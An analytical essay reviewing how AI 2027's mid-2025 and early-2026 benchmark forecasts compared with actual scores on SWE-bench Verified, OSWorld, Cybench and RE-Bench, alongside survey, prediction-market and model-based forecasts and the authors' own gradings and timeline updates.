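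At the mid-2025 deadline, the best scores were ten points below the target on SWE-bench Verified and four points below it on OSWorld-Verified. On Cybench, the best model was within three points of the early 2026 target four months before the deadline, and most forecasters in the survey had expected much slower progress.

Part of the difference comes from where each score started. An S-shaped curve is steepest in the middle, so a benchmark at 35% can gain 40 points in the time that one at 72% gains 15 or 20. Comparing odds instead of points removes this effect. The forecast that SWE-bench Verified scores would rise from 72% to 85% in five months implies that the odds of solving a task would grow six- to sevenfold a year, close to the sixfold growth that Dean expected on Cybench.

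On Cybench, the odds actually grew more than eightfold in 2025. On SWE-bench Verified, they grew by only about 16% between April and August 2025, as the top score rose from 72% to 74.9%, but sixfold over the twelve months to April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%. The twelve-month comparison makes the forecast look better because it ends just after a large jump. Still, it suggests that AI 2027 misjudged the timing of progress over five months more than its speed over a year. The early 2026 targets were less exposed to this kind of error because they had almost 13 months to run.

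In early 2026, when these targets fell due, the AI Futures Project listed the benchmarks it considered most important for the coming year. It noted that, apart from coding time horizons, AI 2027 had made no predictions for them because they didn't exist when it was written. Since AI 2027 did set targets for Cybench and RE-Bench, neither can have been on the list.

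## What other forecasters expected on the same benchmarks

AI 2027's forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high, as were most others made in the same months. A survey of 421 people, a statistical model and a prediction market all pointed to a best score of 86–88% around the end of 2025, but the actual best was 80.9%. On OSWorld, AI 2027 predicted much faster progress than most people in the survey did.

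### The AI Digest survey

AI Digest, a website that publishes explainers about AI, ran the survey from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. It asked respondents to predict the best score on each benchmark by the end of 2025. Two of AI 2027's authors helped create the survey and reported the answers with AI Digest's director in May 2025 (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*).

AI Digest recruited survey respondents mainly through posts on X and its newsletter. According to Epoch AI, 73% said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and 90% by 2040. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction. Many respondents probably had views close to those of AI 2027's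 authors, so the survey can show whether the authors' forecasts differed from those of like-minded people, but it is not an independent check.

| Benchmark | Best score given to respondents at first | Median forecast | Best score at end of 2025 | 80% intervals containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
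| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |

The median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was seven points too high. Some respondents argued that fixing bugs suited reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Others pointed out that companies put particular effort into this benchmark, or that scores usually rise quickly once they reach the steep part of an S-curve. Epoch AI thinks these arguments were broadly right and finds it puzzling that scores weren't closer to 90%. It suggests that models still couldn't solve some of the problems, or that the lower scores were due to chance. Chance is a reasonable explanation, because Anthropic announced a score of 93.9% only 14 weeks after the end of the year.

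If scores had followed an S-curve to the survey's 88% in December, they would have been at 80–84% at the end of August, depending on whether the curve starts at 55.0% or at the 71.7% OpenAI announced for o3 during the survey. AI 2027's 85% was therefore only slightly higher than the survey's forecast implied.

Dean and Lifland rejected o3's 71.7% only five weeks after AI 2027 came out, because it was a best-of-five score. Oddly, their own project later used 72% as the scenario's starting score. If they had already rejected the 71.7% in April, their starting score was lower, and their forecast assumed a gain of more than 13 points.

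Respondents could also give an 80% interval, a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. For SWE-bench Verified, 87% of the 146 valid intervals contained the result, so most of these respondents had allowed for a score as low as 80.9%. This is only weak evidence that they judged their uncertainty well, because all 146 intervals were about the same event. The OSWorld figure may be out of date, since Epoch AI corrected the result from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its analysis. AI 2027's footnotes gave no intervals, so we can't tell whether 75% in August would have been a surprising score under its forecast.

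On Cybench, the median forecast was 20 points too low. Some respondents expected the problems to be hard and did not extend the existing trend. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny. The survey also gave 35% as the best score so far, although US government evaluators had already measured 45% for o1. Starting from 45% instead of 35%, the odds of solving a problem grew five- to sixfold in 2025 rather than more than eightfold. That is slightly less than the sixfold growth Dean forecast.

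Two of AI 2027's authors appear by name in the survey's rankings, Thomas Larsen at 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo at 41st out of 413, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Both did well on Cybench and worst on RE-Bench, where they overestimated progress. Their colleague Jonas Vollmer came 10th and did worst on SWE-bench Verified, also because he overestimated progress. Lifland stayed anonymous because he was in charge of deciding the results.

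Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, came third even though she overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark. In a Planned Obsolescence post reviewing her predictions, she explains the odd 82% score on Cybench. Anthropic had set up only 39 of the 40 problems, and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of those 39.

Survey respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well on the benchmark questions as those who expected them later. The survey therefore gives no sign that the AI 2027 team, or others with similarly short timelines, were unusually bad at forecasting benchmarks. Optimism may still have been common among all respondents. *2025 in AI predictions*, a review of public forecasts, found that most predictions about 2025 had overestimated AI, but cautioned that people who make notable short-term predictions are more likely to expect impressive results.

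### A forecast from release dates

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, February 2025) used past results to forecast scores on three of the same benchmarks. It first fitted a straight line to the ratings of leading models on Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two models' answers. The line predicts the best model's rating at a future date.

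They then fitted an S-shaped curve to predict a benchmark score from a rating:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(az + b))

Here z is the rating, and a and b are numbers chosen to fit the scores of existing models. The predicted score stays below 100% however high the rating is. Ratings have no upper limit, so extending a straight line through them makes more sense than extending one through the benchmark scores.

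To test the method, the researchers fitted it to older models and predicted the scores of newer ones on six other benchmarks. The typical error was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 when they predicted scores directly from release dates. Some of these tests covered only about two months, so they provide little evidence of how well the method works over a year.

Pimpale and colleagues forecast that in January 2026 simple agents would solve 54% of SWE-bench Verified and the best published agents would solve 87%. Their own simple agent had a command line, Python and a file editor, and could send at most 50 messages. It solved about 33% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the best public framework for the same model reached 62.2%.

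The best agents scored about six points lower than forecast, but simple agents scored much higher than forecast. By the summer of 2025, Claude Opus 4 had already scored about 67% with a minimal agent. That agent may have been allowed more than 50 messages, but the comparison suggests that newer models depended less on their frameworks. If so, some of the rapid progress on the leaderboard in 2024 came from better frameworks and could not continue at the same rate.

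On the other two benchmarks the forecasts were too low. The forecast for the best agents' score on Cybench was 66%, and they reached 82%. On RE-Bench the forecast was 0.73, and the best score was 1.13. The researchers had warned that this might happen, because most of their data predated reasoning models. They also noted that developers had put much less work into Cybench than into SWE-bench Verified. The same method could therefore overestimate scores on a benchmark that developers had already worked on heavily and underestimate them on the others.

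Pimpale and colleagues also expected the best agents to reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. Claude Mythos Preview passed 90% on 7 April 2026. The March estimate was very accurate, though partly by luck, since scores had only reached 81% the day before.

### Prediction markets

On Manifold, a website where people bet on future events, the price of an outcome shows roughly how likely traders think it is. The Manifold market *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified* used the survey's question and had a version with cash prizes. The site closed that version on 12 February 2025, seven weeks before AI 2027 came out. At that point, traders gave a 58% chance that the best score by the end of the year would be 85% or more, and a 24% chance that it would be between 75% and 85%, where the result fell. The prices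 imply a median of about 86%.

These prices came from just 15 traders, one of whom complained that people could "only bet pennies". Another thought that 75% could be reached without any new models, and that the result would depend mostly on how many of the tasks were faulty. This trader expected that the score would probably exceed 90% if 3% of the tasks were faulty, but probably not if 7% were.

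A play-money version on Manifold stayed open. By late October, its traders gave a 59% chance to the range that proved correct. They gave 36% to a rise to 85% or more by the end of the year, even though one of them had pointed out that the top leaderboard score had not moved for over two months.

Metaculus collects forecasts without betting. In December 2024, five people answered its question *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified*, and their median forecast was 79.8%, a point below the result. In February 2025, ten people answered the same question in a Metaculus group run by Harvard's AI Safety Student Team, and their median was 94.2%. With so few people in each group, the 14-point difference may be due more to who happened to answer than to what was known at the time.

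### Where the straight line broke

In April 2025, anyone could have made a forecast close to AI 2027's by extending a straight line through Claude Sonnet's three scores from June 2024 to February 2025. That line reaches 84% at the end of August.

The same line reaches 100% in early January 2026, and a score can't go higher, so growth had to slow at some point. An S-curve stays below 100% because it extends the trend in the odds of solving a task instead of the trend in the score. The odds rose from 0.50 to 1 in June 2024 (a score of 33.4%) to 1.65 to 1 in February 2025 (62.3%), or about 16% a month. Six more months at that rate would bring them to 4 to 1, a score of 80%.

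The table extends both curves from the same three scores.

| Date | Straight line | S-curve | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 73% | 72% | 72.7% (Claude Sonnet 4) |
| August 2025 | 84% | 80% | 74.9% (GPT-5) |
| November 2025 | 95% | 86% | 80.9% (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| April 2026 | 113% | 93% | 93.9% (Claude Mythos Preview) |

In May, the line and the S-curve were both almost exactly right. Over the next three months, the best score rose by about two points, while the line rose by eleven. Using the S-curve would have lowered the August forecast by four points, less than half of the line's nine-point error. The S-curve was five points too high for both August and November, then almost right for April 2026.

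The S-curve still assumes that the difficulty of the tasks is spread regularly. OpenAI's programmers estimated that 259 of the 500 tasks would take a person between 15 minutes and an hour, and that only 45 would take longer. If a model could solve every task up to a certain length, and that length doubled at a steady rate, the two doublings from 15 minutes to an hour would add an average of about 26 points each. All later doublings together could add only the last nine points, so the score's growth would slow sharply even though the model was improving as fast as before.

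Real models don't solve tasks strictly in order of length. GPT-5 failed about 125 tasks, so at least 80 of those should take a person no more than an hour. Some had faulty tests, and others were presumably hard for reasons that the time estimates don't capture. Score gains therefore slowed earlier than they would have if models solved tasks in order of length.

The top score on the public leaderboard rose less steadily than the Claude Sonnet scores. A trader on Manifold noted in early 2025 that it had jumped from 54.2% to 62.2% in December, gained a couple of points in early January, and then not moved for over 30 days. In a July comment under wingspan's post, Aaron Staley started from the leaderboard's 75.2% instead, assumed the same monthly gain, and still projected about 82% for the end of August.

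Two older Metaculus questions show the same mistake in dates instead of scores. The median forecast for *When will models hit 75% on SWE-Bench* (2024) was 2 August 2025, but models reached 75% seven weeks earlier, on 12 June. For *When will models hit 90% on SWE-Bench (Verified Version)* (2024), the median in February 2025 was 21 September of that year. The two medians imply a gap of seven weeks between 75% and 90%, but the actual gap was ten months. Forecasters therefore expected 75% too late and 90% much too early, though the groups had only 11 and 13 members and may not have been the same people.

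In her forecasts for 2026, Cotra expected a score of about 80% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The general trend implied about 85%, but she thought progress would probably slow near the top of the scale.

### Where AI 2027 stood apart

AI 2027 forecast a score of 65% on OSWorld by the end of August 2025. The survey's median forecast was 60% for the end of December. Assuming an S-curve from 24.5% to 60%, that implies about 48% at the end of August, 17 points below AI 2027's forecast.

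Part of the difference is that AI 2027 used newer information, starting from Operator's 38%, while the survey's respondents started from 24.5%. Respondents also disagreed about what made the test hard. The optimists saw mostly engineering problems that companies could solve with enough work, while the pessimists thought the test required understanding images, which language models were bad at. The optimists were closer to the truth, partly because agents can do many of the tasks by writing code.

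Other forecasters who knew about Operator also expected more than the survey's median. In February 2025, the ten people answering Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?* (2024) had a median forecast of 70.8% for the end of the year. Manifold's market of the same name, which had only nine traders, implied about 74% that month. Both were within two points of the eventual 72.6%. An S-curve from Operator's score to the Metaculus median passes through about 60% at the end of August, and AI 2027's forecast was still about five points higher than that.

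All these forecasts were for the original OSWorld, but the results came from the easier OSWorld-Verified. In the comments on Manifold's market, Lifland wrote that he wanted to settle the question using the original test, estimating the score if necessary, but AI Digest used the OSWorld-Verified score of 72.6%. If scores on the original would have been about eight points lower, the end-of-2025 result would have been around 65%, and the survey's median was only five points too low.

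Which forecast was more accurate for August depends on the same adjustment. The best agent scored 60.8% on the new version, which is closer to AI 2027's 65% than to the survey's implied 48%. Its estimated score on the original version is 53%, which is closer to the survey's figure.

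## How many months late, and at what fraction of the forecast pace

Agents reached AI 2027's OSWorld target 33 days late and its SWE-bench Verified target 219 days late, if any kind of agent and any announced score counts. Those delays correspond to 82% and 41% of the forecast speed. Other reasonable calculations from the same scores range from about 20% to more than 90%, which matters because several people have used such figures to re-date the whole scenario.

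### Points, months and pace

The simplest measure is how many points short of AI 2027's targets the scores were on 31 August 2025. The best single-attempt score on SWE-bench Verified was 10.1 points short, and the best score on OSWorld-Verified was 4.2 points short. This measure needs no starting score or later results, but it is a poor guide to how long the remaining gap will take to close. Single models were almost 18 points short on OSWorld-Verified and closed that gap in under three months, while the ten-point gap on SWE-bench Verified took seven months to close.

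Lateness is the time from the deadline to the first published score at or above the target. It is easy to understand, but a two-month delay is a proportionally larger miss for a five-month forecast than for a five-year one.

Pace is actual progress divided by forecast progress, so 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. One way to calculate it is to compare score gains at the deadline. AI 2027 forecast a rise of 27 points on OSWorld, from Operator's 38% to 65%, and CoAct-1's 60.8% was a rise of 22.8 points, so the pace was 22.8/27, or 0.84. Another way is to compare the days taken to reach the target. AI 2027 allowed 150 days from publication to the deadline, and Agent S3 passed 65% after 183 days, so the pace was 150/183, or 0.82.

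These two results agree because CoAct-1 was already close to the target in August, but the results for single models differ. The best single model had gained 9.3 of the 27 points by the deadline, which is 0.34 of the forecast pace. Claude Opus 4.5 passed the target 235 days after publication, which is 0.64 of the forecast pace. The calculation from gains leaves out progress after the deadline, while the one from days leaves out how close earlier scores came to the target.

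| Target and rule | Points short on 31 August 2025 | Date reached | Months late | Pace by days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 65%, any agent | 4.2 | 3 October 2025 | 1.1 | 0.82 |
| OSWorld 65%, single model | 17.7 | 24 November 2025 | 2.8 | 0.64 |
| OSWorld 65%, adjusted for the easier version | about 12 | 25 February 2026 | 5.8 | 0.46 |
| SWE-bench Verified 85%, any announced model | 10.1 | 7 April 2026 | 7.2 | 0.41 |
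| SWE-bench Verified 85%, model on general release | 10.1 | 16 April 2026 | 7.5 | 0.40 |

In the adjusted OSWorld row, the target is 73% on OSWorld-Verified. If that rough estimate is right, models reached the OSWorld target nearly as late as the SWE-bench Verified target.

The pace figures are less precise than their two decimal places suggest. The pace on OSWorld would have been 0.98 if Simular had published Agent S3's result one month earlier, and 0.70 if it had published one month later. If Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview a month earlier or later, the pace on SWE-bench Verified would have changed much less, to 0.44 or 0.38, because that wait was much longer.

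### How the starting score changes the answer

AI 2027 gave no starting score for SWE-bench Verified, so the next table shows the pace by gain from each plausible starting score. Each calculation compares only scores of the same kind.

| Starting score | Best score by the deadline | Actual gain | Forecast gain | Pace by gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72%, as in the authors' grading | 74.5% | 2.5 | 13 | 0.19 |
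| 65%, top of the public leaderboard | 75% | 10 | 20 | 0.50 |
| 62.3%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with one attempt | 74.9% | 12.6 | 22.7 | 0.56 |
| 70.3%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with parallel attempts | 80.2% | 9.9 | 14.7 | 0.67 |

The pace in the last row is 3.5 times the pace in the first, although the target, deadline and models are nearly the same. The leaderboard figure was available by mid-July, when 106 of the 150 days had passed. Half the gain in 71% of the time was a pace of about 0.7, which fell to 0.5 only because the leaderboard figure did not change for the rest of the summer.

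AI 2027's own 72% gives by far the worst result. It is very probably o3's score from December 2024, so more than three months had already passed without any improvement when AI 2027 came out. Counting from December instead of April, the forecast allowed about eight months for the 13 points and the models took about fifteen and a half, which raises the pace by days from 0.41 to about 0.54 of the forecast. For OSWorld, counting from January 2025, when Operator scored 38%, raises the pace from 0.82 to about 0.87 for any agent and from 0.64 to about 0.72 for a single model.

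April is the fairer starting point for judging the forecast, because AI 2027 predicted a 13-point gain in five months when it was already clear that scores had changed little since December. December is the better starting point for measuring how fast the technology improves, because it includes months of slow progress as well as fast.

Mythos Preview scored 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified, almost nine points above the forecast 85%, but a calculation based on days ignores the excess. One way to include it is to extend AI 2027's forecast along an S-curve and compare the odds of solving a task. Going from 72% to 85% raises the odds from about 2.6 to 1 to about 5.7 to 1, a 2.2-fold increase in 150 days. By 6 April 2026, when the best score was 80.9%, the odds had grown at 0.26 times that rate. A day later, with Mythos Preview's score, the figure was 0.92.

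AI 2027 never published such a curve, so 0.92 does not measure the accuracy of any forecast in it. The figure does show how much one announcement can change a pace calculated from a single benchmark.

### Weeks or months

In July 2025, wingspan guessed that the two milestones would take six months. This was right for OSWorld, where Agent S3's score came six months to the day after publication. The SWE-bench Verified milestone took another six months.

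The forum post *Checking in on AI-2027* was much more favourable to the forecast. Early that October, its author concluded that the August predictions had come true in September, "late by weeks, not months". The author cited Claude Sonnet 4.5, which on 29 September scored 82% on SWE-bench Verified with parallel attempts and about 62% on OSWorld-Verified. Both scores were three points below target, but the author considered them close enough.

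Counting a near miss as reaching the target is risky, because near the top of a benchmark a small gap in points can take a long time to close. It was a good judgment for OSWorld, where another agent passed the target within the week, but a bad one for SWE-bench Verified, where the missing three points took 190 more days.

Aaron Staley objected at the time, using the post's own choice of scores. He pointed out that, with parallel attempts, AI 2027's forecast had required a gain of about 15 points in five months, or three a month. Anthropic's models had gained about 12 in six months, or two a month, which was 33% slower. He considered this the most lenient reading possible, because nearly all of the gain had come by May. Based on the pace since then, he put progress at over 60% slower than forecast. Counted in days, progress ended up 59% slower, though the model that reached the target did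 so with one attempt per task, which Staley's calculation didn't require.

Part of this disagreement was about what "slower" meant. The post's author reckoned that the scores had taken about five months instead of four and called this 25% slower. On that basis, the "really crazy stuff" that AI 2027 places in January 2027 would move to June 2027, or only to August at 33% slower. But taking 33% longer means working at 75% of the speed. Staley meant that the speed itself was down by a third, which makes everything take 50% longer. That would move January 2027 to November 2027, and he said himself that it was enough to turn two years into three.

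The figures of five months and four months are also doubtful. Lifland's deadline was the end of August, five months after publication, and Sonnet 4.5 came out almost six months after publication. If one accepts that Sonnet 4.5 had reached the targets, the delay was 20%, which is slightly better for AI 2027 than the post's figure.

About eight months later, a reader tracking 53 of AI 2027's claims returned to the discussion and estimated that the 85% score had arrived "roughly 10-12 months" after the mid-2025 target. That estimate is too long, because 7 April is seven months after the end of August and only nine months after the end of June.

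### The authors' 65 percent

The AI Futures Project published its own grading of AI 2027 in February 2026. It concluded that progress on the quantitative predictions was at roughly 65% of the forecast pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. The grading covered progress only through the end of 2025, too early to include a date for reaching 85% on SWE-bench Verified. The text describes progress on that benchmark as surprisingly slow and gives the starting score, the target and the result, but no pace. It doesn't mention OSWorld, and the scores for individual predictions are in a separate spreadsheet.

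The 65% summarises 15 predictions on subjects including AI companies' computing power, revenue and market value, the length of coding tasks that AI can do, and how much AI speeds up AI research. It is therefore not a measurement of the two benchmarks.

Seven of the 15 predictions are about computing power, so they make up almost half of a plain average, which is 75% (the median is 84%). The authors consider this average misleading because they are mostly uncertain about what AI systems can do with a given amount of computing power, and they don't want the result to depend mainly on whether companies bought the chips. They therefore averaged the predictions within each category before combining the categories, which gave 58–66% depending on the method.

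The two averages differ because computing power was mostly on schedule and the category method gives the other predictions more weight. If the seven predictions about computing power averaged 0.9, the other eight must have averaged about 0.62 to produce 0.75 overall.

It also gives a lot of weight to the speed-up of AI research, which the authors call uplift, a category with only one prediction and a score of just 17%. Raising that score to 80% would add about four percentage points to an average of 15 predictions, but almost 13 to an average of, say, five categories.

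Nobody can observe uplift directly, so this score compares the authors' estimate for the end of 2025 with what they had expected in April. After April, they lowered their estimate for early 2025 because METR published a randomised trial in which experienced developers took longer with AI tools than without. Uplift had grown during the year, but from a lower level than they had assumed, and in a reply under the grading the AI Futures Project said that AI 2027 was "arguably" being graded too harshly. A low pace can therefore result from a wrong starting point rather than slow progress. Similarly, changing the starting score on SWE-bench Verified changes the pace from 0.67 to 0.19.

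The result for another prediction also depends on which line counts as the forecast. METR measures how long a coding task can be, in human working time, before AI systems fail too often. For tasks that the systems complete 80% of the time, this length was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of AI 2027's April 2025 model that matched the story, which is slightly ahead of schedule. Compared with AI 2027's original graph, which contained an error, the pace was only 0.66, or about a third slower than forecast.

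The financial forecasts had similarly mixed results. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, whereas AI 2027 had companies reaching that value in June. Lifland later confirmed that revenue and valuation together had scored 80%, while valuation alone had advanced at 44% of the forecast pace.

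For these reasons, 65% seems better treated as a rough impression of 2025 than as a measurement, though it still seems a fair one. It falls between the pace measured in days on SWE-bench Verified and the higher pace for any agent on OSWorld, and it doesn't depend on when one company released one model.

### A higher grade with fewer predictions

By August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* had raised the authors' estimate of progress to roughly 70–90% of AI 2027's speed, depending on which predictions they included and how they combined them. Kokotajlo used about 75% in his own reasoning.

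The new grading left out the mid-2025 benchmark targets and the late-2025 predictions about computing power, so the two scores in AI 2027's footnotes no longer affect the official pace. It's unclear whether the grade went up because the authors dropped the benchmark targets, which were a bad miss. The computing power predictions they dropped had mostly done well, and they kept a measure of public interest in AI that they describe as their biggest error. In the discussion, one of them conceded that it might have been better to exclude that measure too, because public attention doesn't change how fast AI improves. Excluding it would have raised the grade.

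Replacing old targets with new ones is sensible because each pace counts from April 2025, so the pace for a 2026 target already includes any delay from 2025. On OSWorld, for example, AI 2027 set a second target of 80% for the end of April 2026, 392 days after publication.

| OSWorld rule | Pace to 65% | Pace to 80% | Months late for 65% | Months late for 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any agent | 0.82 | 1.03 | 1.1 | on time |
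| Single general model | 0.64 | 0.93 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| Adjusted for the easier version | 0.46 | 0.82 | 5.8 | 2.8 |

The delay shrank under every rule. The pace would have improved somewhat even if the delay hadn't changed, since the same number of days is a smaller share of a longer period. Keeping the 65% target in the grade alongside the 80% target would count a delay that agents have since largely made up.

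AI 2027 has only one target for SWE-bench Verified, so when the authors removed it, the record no longer included its seven-month delay. To grade AI 2027 as a whole, it would have been better to keep the target and use the date a model reached 85%, which the authors knew by August. The resulting pace of 0.41 would have lowered the average slightly.

### From two late scores to a new date

Dividing the scenario's time spans by the pace gives adjusted dates. For example, an event that AI 2027 places in January 2027, 21 months after publication, would take about 32 months at a pace of 0.65 and happen in December 2027. The February grading applies this adjustment to the full takeoff, the rise from automated coding to AI far beyond human ability. The takeoff spans 2027 in the scenario, and at 65% of the speed it would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

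The method is simple, but the result depends heavily on the input. The table applies it to different measurements of the same two benchmarks.

| Measurement | Pace | January 2027 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld, any agent, by days | 0.82 | May 2027 |
| SWE-bench Verified, parallel attempts, by gain | 0.67 | November 2027 |
| OSWorld, single model, by days | 0.64 | December 2027 |
| SWE-bench Verified, one attempt, by days | 0.41 | July 2029 |
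| SWE-bench Verified, from 72%, by gain | 0.19 | May 2034 |

These dates are seven years apart, and none of the measurements is absurd. The last is the least trustworthy because it extends a five-month lull over nine years, but it also follows most directly from the authors' figures for SWE-bench Verified.

Stretching the forecast also assumes that whatever delayed the first targets will delay everything else in proportion. OSWorld offers a small test of this. Agents took 1.22 times the forecast period to pass 65%, so a proportional delay would have put the first agent at 80% on about 25 July 2026, but one reached it on 20 April. For single general models, a proportional delay would have meant 8 December 2026, but the actual date was 28 May. If the delay had stayed the same number of days, single models would have reached 80% around 24 July, which is closer but still too late. One benchmark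 isn't enough to decide the question, but this one doesn't support the idea that early delays grow with the length of the forecast.

Wingspan, however, argued that AI 2027's first predictions were the easiest to make, because they were closest to what AI could already do. If even those were late, the intelligence explosion, which involves many more unknowns, should be later still. That is a reasonable argument about the difficulty of the steps, but a one-month change in a release date is also a much larger share of a five-month forecast than of a 21-month one. Wingspan acknowledged this, noting that a company might delay a model by a month for marketing reasons and that July might be a low point between releases.

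Lifland replied that the scores should move people only slightly towards longer timelines. He objected to wingspan's bolded statement that AI 2027's dates were unlikely to be met, because it drew too much from a few early data points, but he added that he might have agreed with it before seeing any of them. The authors' own median forecasts were already later than 2027, and anyone who expected AGI in 2031 already had reason to doubt a scenario that put it in 2027.

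He also rejected stretching as a way to write a slower scenario. When wingspan suggested an "AI 2030" version of the plot, Lifland said the team was in the early stages of something similar, but that it would be a new best guess for a world with longer timelines, not the old plot with later dates. One problem with stretching is that a delay also changes the conditions for takeoff. In the February grading, training compute and the number of human researchers are expected to grow more slowly in later years, so a later takeoff would have less growth in both to support it. This correction alone, without any change to the benchmarks, moves the simple stretch's range of late 2027 to mid-2029 back to mid-2028 to mid-2030.

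Cole Wyeth, commenting on the October post, had objected that an error of a month or two is large for so short a forecast. Wyeth also doubted that even a hardcore sceptic of AI 2027 would have been much further off. According to a later reply in that exchange, if AI 2027's accuracy is poor, its other predictions needn't all be slow by the same factor. Some could be late by much more and others could come early, which those who stretched the timeline had missed.

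This seems to me the strongest point in the debate, and the other benchmarks bear it out.

Epoch AI compared the median forecasts in AI Digest's survey with the results for 2025. By the same calculation from gains, progress was 0.78 times the forecast pace on SWE-bench Verified, 1.06 times on RE-Bench, 1.35 times on OSWorld and 1.74 times on Cybench. Slowing all four forecasts to fit the SWE-bench Verified result would have made the other three less accurate, because scores on those benchmarks rose faster than forecast.

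Events in the scenario have also arrived out of order. The reader who tracked 53 claims noticed that hacking ability, pressure on AI companies' security and government contracts were becoming real while some headline capabilities were still late or unclear. In AI 2027, the security problems follow from very strong agents. Stretching the timeline uniformly can't reproduce this change in order, because it delays every event by the same factor.

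### What moved the authors' forecasts

In August 2026, Kokotajlo was forecasting when the automated coder would arrive, meaning an AI so useful that a leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using it to write code. At 75% of AI 2027's speed, it would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. His three other methods, based on uplift, revenue and METR's task lengths, gave similar dates. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, he then moved his forecast one month earlier to take the 75% into account.

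The authors' forecasts had moved by much more than that for other reasons, lengthening during 2025 and shortening again the next spring. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months, and that Lifland's had moved by a similar amount. They gave METR's measurements as a main reason. Kokotajlo now thought that the length of coding task AI could handle was doubling every four months instead of every five and a half. He was also so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he cut the task length he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one.

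That update came out on 2 April 2026, five days before Mythos Preview. Coding agents had made no progress on SWE-bench Verified all winter, but Kokotajlo and his colleagues thought progress in those months had been faster than they expected.

FutureSearch (2026), whose forecasters had contributed to AI 2027's timelines paper, wrote that the authors drifted towards FutureSearch's more cautious position during 2025 and then abruptly moved back. FutureSearch had once found the scenario far-fetched but now thought many of its specific predictions were "scarily close" to reality.

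The AI Futures Project's most recent update, published on 10 November 2026, shows the largest change in tone. It is titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". According to Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), it was one of several reactions to a report by METR from inside Anthropic. Zvi put the chance of an AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, lower than the Project did, and thought that many people were only now making changes they should have made months earlier. He also warned against treating 2027 as the baseline, because with exponential growth a small change in the rate of acceleration can move the date a long way.
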